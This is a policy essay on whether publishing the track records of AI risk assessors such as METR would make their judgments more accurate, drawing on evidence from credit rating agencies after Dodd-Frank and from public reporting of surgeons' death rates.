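The cases are also not a random sample. People usually return to an assessment after an incident or a public argument, so they are more likely to find underestimates of risk. A rating that was too high may lead a developer to add safeguards, after which nobody looks at it again. A developer that never re-examined its judgments would have no errors in this record, while Anthropic appears often because it publishes long reports, lets outsiders criticise them and sometimes admits mistakes.

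## Whether those who rely on assessments act on the record

Bond issuers appear to choose rating agencies more by name and size than by past performance. AI developers would have even less reason to drop an assessor with a poor record, because they have few alternatives and may not want a stricter one. Published records will probably change who gets the work only if a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer presses developers to act on them.

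### How publication is meant to work

Bai (2010), in *The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies*, says the SEC's disclosure rules were meant to make it costly for agencies to give in to their clients, and to help smaller agencies with good results win business from Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

For either to happen, the published figures must show which agencies judged badly, and someone who can take business away from those agencies must read them. That business must also be worth more than the agency gained by being lenient.

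In the bond market, investors lose money when a rating is too high, but issuers pick the agency. Investors can still influence the choice by demanding a higher interest rate on bonds rated by an agency they distrust, which gives issuers a reason to hire a more trusted one. Agencies say reputation is their biggest asset, and Bai cites a 2003 Federal Reserve paper by Covitz and Harrison as evidence that concern for reputation restrains them.

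But an issuer could also use a record to find the most generous agency. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* (Chu, 2013) compares the hiring of agencies for commercial mortgage securities to an auction. Each agency "bids" by stating the standard that a security must meet to be AAA, and investors see only the most favourable ratings. In such a market, an agency whose AAA securities had often defaulted might attract some issuers because of that record, as long as investors weren't paying attention to it.

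### When reputation is enough

*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models when concern for reputation keeps a rating agency honest. Investors in the model don't know whether the agency is committed to honesty or will inflate ratings when that is profitable, so they judge it by how its past ratings turned out. The threat of losing their trust keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If rating complex products becomes a major source of income, a self-interested agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

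Some simple arithmetic, separate from their model, shows what publication could add. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $40 million by grading a risky new product generously. It also expects $50 million from its ordinary business over the next five years, and will lose some of that if clients find out.

| Chance that clients find out | Ordinary business that then leaves | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
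|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All of it | $25 million | Yes |
| 90% | All of it | $45 million | No |
| 90% | A tenth | $4.5 million | Yes |

Publication can make clients more likely to find out. But if nine-tenths of the business stays anyway, the agency would lose only $5 million even if clients were certain to find out.

Moody's results before the crisis fit the model. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarises Cornaggia and colleagues' study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Between 2000 and 2008, structured products were the agency's largest source of revenue, and they defaulted unusually often at every grade. Bonds from public bodies brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often. However, structured products were newer and harder to rate, which could explain some of the difference without bad faith.

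### A test of whether issuers follow the record

Bai tested whether rating agencies with better results won more business. The study covers the long-term ratings that seven agencies gave industrial companies, financial institutions and insurers from 2000 to 2009. The agencies rated these issuers in broadly similar ways, so the issuers had little reason to prefer one agency's method to another's.

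For each year, Bai compared an agency's share of new issuer-paid ratings with its results over the previous one and three years. There were four measures of performance:

- the default ratio (defaults as a share of all ratings)
- the share of investment-grade ratings that fell to junk or default, known as "fallen angels"
- the frequency of rating changes
- the frequency of large changes, of three or more steps in a year.

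Data vendors such as Bloomberg had sold the underlying data since the 1990s, long before the SEC's rules, so issuers could get it, at least through their financial advisers.

The figures for industrial companies show the pattern:

| Agency | Share of new ratings, 2000–2009 | Average one-year default ratio |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | 42.7% | 5% |
| Moody's | 31.1% | 6% |
| Fitch | 16.9% | 1% |
| JCR (Japan) | 3.5% | 1% |
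| R&I (Japan) | 3.0% | 0% |
| DBRS (Canada) | 2.8% | 2% |

The seventh agency, A.M. Best, rated only insurers. Higher one-year default ratios tended to go with more new ratings, with a correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.47 for financial institutions and close to zero for insurers. If issuers had rewarded low default ratios, the agencies with the most defaults should have had the smallest shares.

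That correlation might only mean that the big agencies were already big. Bai therefore ran a regression on 154 annual market shares to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. An agency's share over the previous three years was by far the best predictor, with a coefficient of 0.85. An agency that had held 10 percentage points more of the market than a rival could expect to hold 8.5 points more in the current year if their results were the same.

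None of the eight performance figures (four measures over two periods) showed a clear reward for better results. For the only figure close to statistical significance, agencies that had made more large rating changes, a sign of worse performance, had larger market shares.

Bai also ran the analysis on only the issuers outside each agency's home region, because a Canadian company, for example, might choose a Canadian agency for convenience. Past market share again mattered most. Agencies with more fallen angels won slightly less business the next year, which fits the theory, but the evidence was weak and the effect disappeared in more recent years.

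Even from 2007 to 2009, when the financial crisis should have made issuers most likely to start paying attention to agencies' records, an agency's past market share was again the only factor that clearly mattered. Bai also compared the three years before and after the 2006 Act and found no significant overall shift in the market. Moody's share of new industrial ratings rose from 21.5% to 37.5%, although it had the highest default ratio of the decade, while DBRS's share fell from 4.4% to 0.3%.

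### How far to trust the result

The study's default ratio combines all grades, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. An agency that rates many weak companies will have a high ratio even if it correctly calls them weak. R&I's ratio of zero may reflect its Japanese clients more than its analysts. The positive correlation is therefore not evidence that issuers prefer inaccurate agencies. If some issuers used a fairer measure, the study could have missed it.

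The test for the crisis years is also weak because it has only 48 observations. Within its margin of error, an extra percentage point of defaults could have accompanied anything from a loss of nearly three points of market share to a gain of nearly four. The full sample narrows that range to between about −0.6 and +0.7 points, which is better evidence that issuers did not react much.

Even with the full sample, the regression mainly tests for quick reactions. If an agency had slowly lost clients over ten years because of poor results, its market share over the previous three years would already reflect most of the loss, and the regression would show the effect as coming from past share.

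Bai also could not account for differences in fees, which are confidential. The market shares came from the 10 percent samples, which could leave out classes with fewer than 500 issuer-paid ratings. This may be why DBRS appears to have had no new insurance ratings in the decade, although it reported 120 outstanding at the end of 2009.

Bai's explanation for the result is that the data took too much work to use. Moody's 10 percent sample alone had 463,061 rows, and agencies sorted and labelled their ratings differently. Relying on an agency's name was easier, and a company that hired Moody's did not have to justify the choice to investors. If Bai is right, the common tables that the SEC required from 2015 should have helped smaller agencies.

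### Whether smaller agencies have gained ground

Smaller rating agencies have gained market share, but slowly. The big three held 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023 (SEC, 2025). Their share was 96.5% at the end of 2012 (Carrier Management, 2013), so they lost 2.3 points in the first five years and about the same in the next eleven, which included most of the time that common performance tables had been available. Outstanding ratings respond slowly to new business because they include many old bonds, but these figures show no rapid shift to agencies with better records.

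The big three's share also varies widely between markets, which the total doesn't show. Government bonds make up more than three-quarters of all ratings, and the big three have nearly 99% of those. They have only 67% of ratings for asset-backed securities, where DBRS has 23% and a newer agency, KBRA, has 10%. They have 59% of ratings for insurers, where A.M. Best has more than any other agency.

The big three's failures in rating mortgage products before 2007 may have helped their competitors in asset-backed securities, which include those products. The evidence is suggestive, partly because DBRS had recently moved many ratings from government bonds to asset-backed securities. Bancroft (2025) reported in *Fitch Holds Lead in ABS Ratings, Kroll Loses Ground* that the big three still dominated the main non-mortgage sectors, while five agencies shared the residential mortgage business more widely.

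A new rating agency can also win work by giving generous ratings. The *ESMA public response annex* (2026) lists several Financial Times articles about private credit, meaning loans made outside banks and public bond markets. They include a November 2025 article about the new rating agencies behind the boom in such lending, and an October article reporting a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that private loan ratings might be "systemically" inflated. Growth in small agencies' market share therefore does not by itself show that investors are rewarding accuracy.

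*Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) tests the effects of lost reputation more directly. It examines ratings of commercial mortgage securities after a procedural mistake shut S&P out of a large part of that market. Most of these securities had ratings from several agencies, so the study could compare S&P's standards with those of its competitors. S&P became more lenient relative to its competitors than it had been before, and it recovered some of its lost business over the same period.

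This is only one episode, and S&P lost the work over a procedural mistake, not a poor forecasting record. But it shows that if the people who choose the agency prefer high ratings, an agency that has lost business may try to win it back with higher ones.

### Why investors keep to familiar names

Investors can refuse bonds rated by agencies they distrust, and some do this to keep smaller agencies out. GAO found that private contracts and investment guidelines often named particular agencies, which made it harder for others to enter the market. According to Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the US, accepts only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes. A smaller agency's ratings would not help an issuer sell bonds to those programmes, even if the agency published an excellent record.

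The US government has also chosen rating agencies by size, despite its great power to reward accuracy. When the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending for companies in 2020, it required them to have investment-grade ratings from "major" agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* blames regulation for much of this. From the 1930s, American regulators used ratings to decide which bonds banks and other institutions could hold. Issuers then needed a rating to sell to these institutions, whether or not investors found it informative, and they shopped for the most lenient agency that could supply one. The foundation favours abolishing the registration system, so its account is not neutral, but the argument would also apply to AI. If the law required an approved assessor to sign off on a model before release, developers would have a reason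 to look for the most lenient approved assessor.

### Senator Franken's proposal

In May 2010, Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed that a board, instead of issuers, choose which agencies get rating work. The board would base its choices on the agencies' performance, so a better record would lead directly to more business.

Senator Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate banking committee, called the idea sound but feared that the board might assign work to an agency that could not do it, because agencies differed in size and ability. Congress dropped the plan from the final Dodd-Frank Act because the effects of such a large change had not been studied enough. It asked the SEC for a study instead, which led to no rule.

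The plan also assumed, as Bai points out, that someone had already calculated and ranked the agencies' results. The statistics that agencies published in 2010 were too inconsistent for that. A board would have needed a way to give new agencies some work before they had a record, or it would have protected the incumbents it was meant to challenge.

Bai suggested that the board rank agencies and let issuers hire any of them, even the lowest ranked. Issuers would have to explain their choice to investors in their registration documents, with reference to the agency's record.

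Another proposal would give the people who bear the losses the final say over who does the assessing. In 2020, a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended that bondholders ratify the issuer's choice of rating agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI developer could similarly propose an assessor for its insurer or a group of large customers to accept or reject.

### Who chooses an AI assessor

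AI developers usually choose their outside assessors, and they also control access to their models, so they could punish an assessor for being right. Brundage and colleagues add that participation is voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that assessors are funded by a mix of philanthropy and company payments.

There are also few assessors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Many assessors specialise, for example SecureBio in biological risks and Apollo in deception by AI models. A developer that dropped a poor assessor might struggle to find another with the same expertise, and good assessors might already have more requests than they could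 handle.

Because there are few AI developers, an assessor they pay may also depend too heavily on each one. The SEC bars a rating agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its annual revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported that the SEC refused to exempt the agency Egan-Jones from this rule in March 2026. An AI assessor paid entirely and equally by its clients would need at least eleven of them to comply. If it had five, losing one over an unwelcome report would cut its income by 20%.

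Readers do not always know who made an assessment. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Nobody outside the company can then match a judgment to an assessor's record or avoid assessors who have been wrong before.

Customers have even less power when developers assess their own models. A bond issuer that dislikes Moody's can hire Fitch and sell the same bond, but a customer who distrusts Anthropic's risk reports can only buy another company's model, which may be worse for their purpose or lack a comparable report.

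### Who else could use a record

Regulators, insurers and public buyers have not yet had track records for AI assessors, but their incentives and their behaviour in other markets give some idea of how they might use them.

Insurers have the clearest financial motive to check assessors' records, because they pay when a risk turns out to be larger than they thought. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, but that the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers treat audited models differently from unaudited ones. An insurer that gave better terms for audited models would want to know which auditors had been right, while one that excluded AI would have no reason to check.

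Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, particularly for health and defence. A government department could go further and accept only assessors that publish their past judgments. Its officials might not read those judgments, though, since the Federal Reserve's emergency lending shows how easily a buyer in a hurry chooses established names.

A regulator is more likely than customers to make good use of the record. It could examine each past judgment individually, including the confidential evidence, so it would not need enough cases to calculate a reliable accuracy rate. It could also withdraw an assessor's accreditation, or assign a second assessor when the first had a history of missed warnings. Customers would have to change suppliers to act on the record, so one attentive regulator might achieve more than thousands of them.

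The public is more likely to respond to something simple. Bai cites a field experiment by Edward Russo in which shops listed products in order of unit price, and shoppers saved an average of 2%. Bai also cites Del Guercio and Tkac's study of Morningstar, a company that gives investment funds star ratings. Investors put money into funds that gained a star and took it out of funds that lost one, and they responded to the stars as well as to the funds' performance. A star rating for AI assessors might be just as influential, but many of the ratings would be due to luck because each assessor would have only a few dozen judgments.

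Journalists and commentators already do some of this work without a formal record. The Next Web drew attention to the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, and Zinner compared the company's two November statements about research speed. Such writers cannot take work away from an assessor, but they can embarrass it and alert people who can. But they can only report what companies disclose, and Brundage and colleagues warn that hostile coverage of safety incidents may encourage developers to hide information and assessors to soften their conclusions.

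## Whether publication makes assessors more accurate or only more cautious

If an assessor calls an AI model safe and the model then causes harm, everyone can see the mistake. A false warning is much harder to notice, because few people ask whether the safeguards that followed it were necessary. An assessor that must publish its record can therefore protect it by judging more accurately or by warning more often. Clients may ignore the record, as Bai found bond issuers mostly did, but publication could still have either effect because assessors also worry about lawsuits, regulators and the press.

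### Why an assessor might warn too often

Rating agencies face the same lopsided risk, because investors may sue over an investment-grade bond that defaults, but nobody sues over a junk bond that pays in full. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) reports that S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.4 billion to settle government cases over its ratings of mortgage products.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, summarises Goel and Thakor's (2011) argument about what should happen if rating agencies are penalised only for ratings that prove too high. An agency may research borrowers more carefully, which makes its ratings more informative. It may also blur its ratings or push them lower than the evidence supports.

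Some simple arithmetic shows how the second effect destroys information. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has a dangerous ability. A missed warning would cost the assessor *M*, and a false warning would cost it *F*. The assessor does better by warning whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed warning are equally bad for an assessor, it warns when it thinks a model is more than 50% likely to be dangerous. If a missed warning is 19 times as bad, it warns above 5%, so a model it considers 6% likely to be dangerous gets the same warning as one it considers 90% likely to be.

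The wish to look unbiased can have a similar result. In a model by Morris (2001), an adviser who fears seeming prejudiced recommends whatever looks unprejudiced, regardless of their beliefs, so the policymaker learns nothing. An AI evaluator that critics call too friendly with developers could issue a warning to prove its independence. But evaluators also depend on developers for access, which discourages warnings, so the two pressures may partly cancel out.

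### Corporate bond ratings after Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 raised the penalties for inaccurate credit ratings. Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether this made rating agencies more accurate or only harsher, using 26,625 announcements by Moody's, S&P and Fitch about the bonds of non-financial US companies. Of these, 18,606 dated from between January 2006 and the passage of the Act, and 8,019 from then until May 2012. They counted a junk rating as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year.

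After adjusting for companies' finances, the volatility of their shares and other factors, Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, a rise of about 14 percentage points in its probability. The unadjusted figures moved the other way as companies recovered from the recession. The average rating rose from BB+ to BBB−, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%.

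Investors also reacted less to downgrades, as one would expect if they thought agencies were issuing some of them for self-protection:

| Average price change around a downgrade | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company's bonds | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| The company's shares | −2.46% | −1.25% |

The difference is significant at the 5% level for bonds but only at the 10% level for shares. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

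Dimitrov and colleagues found further evidence suggesting that agencies were protecting their reputations. Moody's and S&P have the most future income to lose in industries where Fitch, their main rival, has a small share of the market. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in the quarter of industries where Fitch's share was smallest, but by only about a third elsewhere.

The measure of false warnings has a serious weakness, however, because a junk rating doesn't predict that a bond will default within a year. In GAO's example matrix, only one of 700 BB borrowers defaulted during the year, so nearly all the rest would count as false warnings. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years and when they counted only ratings of B+ or lower, but most such bonds also survive two years. The measure therefore mainly reflects how many bonds the agencies called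 junk.

The sample also contained no investment-grade bond that defaulted within a year, before or after the Act, so the study could detect a downside of extra caution but not its main benefit, which would be fewer missed warnings.

### Evidence that ratings improved

deHaan compared corporate ratings from before the financial crisis with those from after it, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study covers non-financial companies and includes ratings that agencies left unchanged as well as those they announced.

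| Measure | 2004 to June 2007 | July 2009 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defaulting bonds that were investment grade a year earlier | 27.1% | 0% |
| Share of non-defaulting bonds rated junk | 41.5% | 33.7% |
| Ranking score (about 0.5 is worthless, 1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Share of ratings that fell by more than three steps in a year | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The ranking score is the best evidence here because, like the Gini coefficient that S&P recommended to the SEC, it measures only the order of the ratings. An agency that lowered every rating by one step would keep the same score, so greater caution alone can't explain the improvement.

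Caution could explain the fall in missed defaults, though, and the fall may also depend on only a few companies. The 27.1% represents about 82 ratings. Because deHaan counted each agency's rating of each bond separately, a few large bankruptcies could account for most of those ratings.

deHaan also found that lenders relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis, even though the ratings had not become worse. Interest rates on loans followed ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to a rating. deHaan's explanation is that the failure of mortgage ratings had damaged the agencies' names. Lenders turned away from Fitch less than from its two rivals, which had played a larger part in the failures, and they began to use ratings more again from mid-2011.

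On this account, investors reacted less to downgrades because they distrusted the agencies, not because the downgrades had become less accurate. But this doesn't obviously explain why reactions weakened most in industries where Fitch had a small market share, since distrust of Moody's and S&P should have weakened reactions in every industry.

The choice of baseline also matters. *The New Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2015) separated the period before the crisis from the crisis itself. It found that a downgrade of a non-financial company lowered its bond prices by an average of 0.71% before the crisis and 1.12% after Dodd-Frank. Reactions were strongest during the crisis, which Dimitrov and colleagues included in their "before" period. This difference in baseline probably accounts for much of the disagreement about prices, although Jankowitsch and colleagues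 also measured price changes over a much longer period around each downgrade.

Jankowitsch and colleagues found a weaker reaction after the Act (0.31%) than before the crisis (0.59%) for banks and other financial companies, whose risks are harder to judge from outside. AI models may be more like these companies, because outsiders can see little of the evidence behind an assessment.

The disagreement about false warnings is harder to resolve. The unadjusted figures fell in both studies. After adjustment, deHaan still found that false warnings had become less common, while Dimitrov and colleagues found they had become more common. One likely reason is that Dimitrov and colleagues allowed for the volatility of companies' shares, which had fallen, so their model predicted fewer junk ratings than the agencies gave. deHaan left volatility out of the main tests to avoid losing bankrupt companies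 whose shares had stopped trading. But adding it changed few of deHaan's results, so volatility may not be the whole explanation.

*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) suggests one way agencies might have improved. It found that after the Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, and those upgrades were less likely to end in a reversal or default. Downgrades changed little. This caution was useful because the agencies demanded more evidence before giving good news.

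*Do Rating Agencies Behave Defensively for Higher Risk Issuers?* examines the adjustments analysts make to ratings using their own judgment. For companies closer to default, these adjustments reduced both missed defaults and false warnings. If agencies had only been protecting themselves, they would have missed fewer defaults but issued more false warnings.

Taken together, these studies make it more likely than not that corporate ratings improved after the crisis, and that agencies also became somewhat harsher.

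### What publication itself contributed

None of these studies shows the effect of publishing a track record. Dodd-Frank combined new disclosure duties with greater legal liability and closer supervision. Only the liability provisions and the SEC's stronger penalty powers took effect immediately. The standardised performance statistics became compulsory in 2015, after the data in both main studies ended.

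Agencies had been publishing performance figures since 2007, so Dimitrov and colleagues mainly compare agencies that published under weaker penalties with those under stronger ones. Their findings are therefore a reason to worry about fines and lawsuits more than about publication.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that the SEC effectively restored the agencies' protection from lawsuits, so even the strength of the legal threat is uncertain.

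Dimitrov and colleagues tried to link their results to the Act by changing when the "after" period began. The effects were weaker with a July 2009 start, when an early bill contained little about rating agencies, and grew stronger as the start moved closer to the Act's passage. This fits their explanation, but any gradual tightening that began after the recession would produce the same pattern.

Rating agencies had earlier faced scrutiny without the new liability. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, critics accused the agencies of reacting too slowly, and in 2002 Congress ordered the SEC to investigate them. deHaan cites studies that found better corporate ratings from 2002 onward, and Dimitrov and colleagues cite evidence that ratings also became stricter. Public criticism may have made agencies both more accurate and more cautious, though this episode did not test the effect of publishing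 a record.

A better test would compare assessors that had to publish with similar ones that did not. Ainsworth, Huang and Svec came closer in *The Causes and Consequences of Split Credit Ratings* by checking whether a change they found in US bond ratings also appeared in the other G7 countries, but they too were measuring the effect of the whole Act. The best comparison comes from medicine.

### Surgeons' death rates in New York and Pennsylvania

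In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published hospital and surgeon figures that November. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared changes in these two states with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994. Using records of elderly patients, they studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, as well as those who had bypass surgery. Surgeons can often decline to perform a bypass, but hospitals have little choice about who arrives with a heart attack. By studying all heart attack patients, they could therefore see what happened to those whom surgeons turned away.

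The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, as intended. Surgeons also performed more bypass operations, but more of them were on healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the study, hospitals also gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

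A published death rate can fall while more people die. Suppose 1,000 patients need surgery, 800 of them moderately ill and 200 severely ill. Surgery kills 2% of the moderately ill and 15% of the severely ill, but 25% of the severely ill die if they get another treatment instead. If surgeons operate on everyone, 46 patients die, a death rate of 4.6%. If they give the severely ill the other treatment, the death rate for surgery falls to 2%, but 66 patients die in total.

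| What surgeons do | Deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 46 | 4.6% | 46 |
| Decline the severely ill | 16 | 2.0% | 66 |

Adjusting for patients' health should remove the reward for declining them, but Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why it may not:

- Surgeons know things about a patient that the state's database does not record, so they can still pick those likely to do well.
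- Good and bad surgeons probably differ most in their results with very ill patients. A bad surgeon who operates on healthier people is therefore harder to tell from a good one.
- Results for very ill patients vary more. If a surgeon fears disgrace more than they value praise, a fair chance of either is still a reason to say no.

Surgeons reported the same behaviour. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

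Earlier studies of New York reached more favourable conclusions, finding large improvements in care and evidence that highly rated hospitals and doctors gained market share. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies looked only at patients who had the operation, so the apparent improvements could reflect healthier patients rather than better surgery. Their own evidence that average mortality rose, by 0.45 percentage points, was statistically marginal, according to the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*. Their data also cover only the first two to four years after publication, which may be too short for hospitals to have improved much.

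*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) says that reviews of the wider evidence find mostly positive effects on patients, perhaps including fewer deaths, but that results vary greatly between studies. (PCI is a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries without major surgery.) A more recent review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), found modest improvements in some outcomes, along with avoidance of risky cases and less willingness to try new techniques.

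Avoidance seems to be worst in emergencies. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* cites evidence that heart attack patients whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood are less likely to get PCI in states that publish results. These patients often die whatever the doctor does. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* explains that deaths after PCI are usually due to how ill the patient already was, and rarely to a complication of the procedure. A death rate is therefore a poor measure of a doctor's skill, and doctors have good reason to fear being judged by it.

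Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from Dranove's study and a later one by Chen and Meinecke that report cards improve care only when the public can see them, and that this is also when providers select patients. If so, keeping feedback confidential would prevent patient selection but also lose the improvement. Two studies can't settle the question. Leivaditis and colleagues describe how surgeons had used private records of their results to improve since the 1950s, though private review also failed to stop years of excess deaths among children having heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary.

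### How an AI assessor could protect its record

The easiest way for an AI assessor to avoid a bad record is to write judgments that nobody can score. A rule could require assessors to name an outcome, a deadline and a probability or range in each judgment, and to publish how many of their judgments did not. But assessors may then concentrate on whatever is easy to measure. Ainsworth and colleagues cite research showing that after Dodd-Frank, credit rating agencies relied more on financial figures, which are easier to defend in court than an analyst's impressions. Other research found that this improved predictions of default. AI assessors might not see the same improvement, because the hardest risks to measure, such as deception by a model, may also be the most serious.

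Publishing false warnings as well as missed ones would expose an assessor that raised the alarm about every model, and scoring the stated probabilities would remove some of the temptation. If an assessor believes that a danger has probability *p* but states *q*, its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* = *p*. An assessor that believes 10% but says 50% can expect a score of 0.25, while honesty would give it 0.09. But someone has to find out which warnings were false. That means testing models with their safeguards removed, which is expensive and carries risks of its own. An assessor may also expect the public to remember one missed disaster and ignore its average score.

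The surgeons' record suggests that declining hard cases could do the most damage. An evaluator could agree to test only modest models, or leave out the kinds of danger it finds hardest to judge. A developer can't refuse to assess its own models, but it can omit a risk from its report. The remedy is to list all major models and all the main risks, as Dranove and colleagues started from all heart attack patients, and show who assessed or declined each one. A regulator could also assign some cases. Both rules have drawbacks. An evaluator may have good reason to decline if it lacks the expertise or time, and forcing a small group that specialises in deception to judge biological risks would produce a bad assessment. The list could also reveal that a company had an unreleased model.

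A subtler way for assessors to improve their published record is to retire a judgment early, much as a credit rating agency withdraws a rating. Death rates for heart surgery commonly include anyone who dies within 30 days, even after leaving hospital, so discharging a dying patient does not improve the figures. AI assessors could be required to track each judgment for a fixed period, such as two years, whether or not the model was still on sale. Someone would then have to keep old models and logs and pay for tests that no longer affect any product.

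Assessors could also game the record by not issuing new judgments. deHaan points out that if a record counted only rating announcements, an agency could improve its recorded accuracy by not updating the ratings it was unsure about. Counting every judgment still in force on fixed dates would fix this, but it would be unfair to some assessors, because an old judgment may look wrong only because the assessor has had no access to the model since.

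Finally, an assessor can copy the others, so that if they are all wrong, none looks worse than its competitors. The bond evidence is somewhat reassuring. Ainsworth and colleagues found that Moody's and S&P gave different ratings to 52% of new corporate bonds before Dodd-Frank and 58% after it, with no similar change in the other G7 countries. They think the agencies were doing more research of their own. To discourage copying, a rule could make assessors submit their judgments privately and publish them on the same day. But METR's reviews start from Anthropic's own risk reports, so METR would have to record its estimate before reading the company's. Secrecy could also stop one assessor from telling another about a danger it had just found.

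### When extra caution is worth having

Extra warnings may be justified when a missed warning could mean a catastrophe. If a missed danger would do 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary warning, an assessor should warn once the probability of danger reaches 5%. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the ratio could be far higher. The 2026 assessments also erred mostly towards too little concern, so somewhat more caution could make future ones more accurate.

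Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. An assessor warns about 10 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Once it has to publish its record, it warns about 40, including all 5. It now catches one more dangerous model but gives 29 more false warnings. That change is worthwhile if the extra model could have killed thousands of people and each false warning means a few weeks of delay.

Warning more often fails if developers stop taking the warnings seriously. If they acted on a random half of the 40 warnings, they would stop only two or three of the dangerous models on average, fewer than the four they stopped when warnings were rare. False warnings can also do direct harm. For example, restricting a model that is good at finding software flaws may delay repairs that would have prevented attacks. Assessors can reduce both problems by publishing probabilities with their warnings, because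 a board or regulator can then treat a 6% risk differently from a 90% risk.

This defence of caution applies to assessors that examine a dangerous model and warn about it too readily, but not to those that refuse to examine it. A surgeon who turns away the sickest patients improves their own record without making those patients any safer. If evaluators avoided the most capable AI models to protect their records, the public would lose the assessments it needs most, and a record that listed only completed assessments would not show that any were missing.

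## What must stay confidential, and who bears the cost of publishing

Developers can limit what assessors publish. If assessors had a duty to publish their past judgments, they might have to negotiate with developers over every entry unless the law set the terms in advance. The best evidence of how such negotiations go comes from METR, whose terms with Anthropic changed several times during 2026.

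### What developers let evaluators publish

| METR's publication (2026) | What the developer could do | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Decide which of its non-public evidence METR could release, with no editorial control | The key claims, without some of the supporting details |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | The whole review |
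| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | The main conclusions, without most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review, yet removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company commented and kept all their conclusions. But they had worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they had relatively little confidential material to publish. The staff who wrote the November assessment, by contrast, had spent weeks with internal data. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because evaluators with better access have more material that could be redacted.

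Vetoes threaten a track record more than redactions do. If a developer blocks a whole review, readers may never learn that the assessor made a judgment, so they can't later count it as right or wrong. With redactions, the judgment stays on record. In November, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

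In mid-October, Anthropic announced terms for evaluators with employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company says it cannot veto their findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories. Anthropic decides what falls into each category, so the limit depends on how the company interprets them. METR describes the November redaction right more broadly, as covering any non-public information.

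### Whether the verdict is enough

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, as with information about computing power and training. A track record can leave out most of this. To score a forecast, a reader needs its exact wording and date, the model version, any stated probability, the rule for deciding whether it came true, and the result.

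Outsiders can check a judgment when they can see the result. If an evaluator says a public model cannot do a certain task, anyone with access to that version can test the claim. But if the evaluator says a company's research has doubled in speed, only people with the company's internal data can check it properly. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate.

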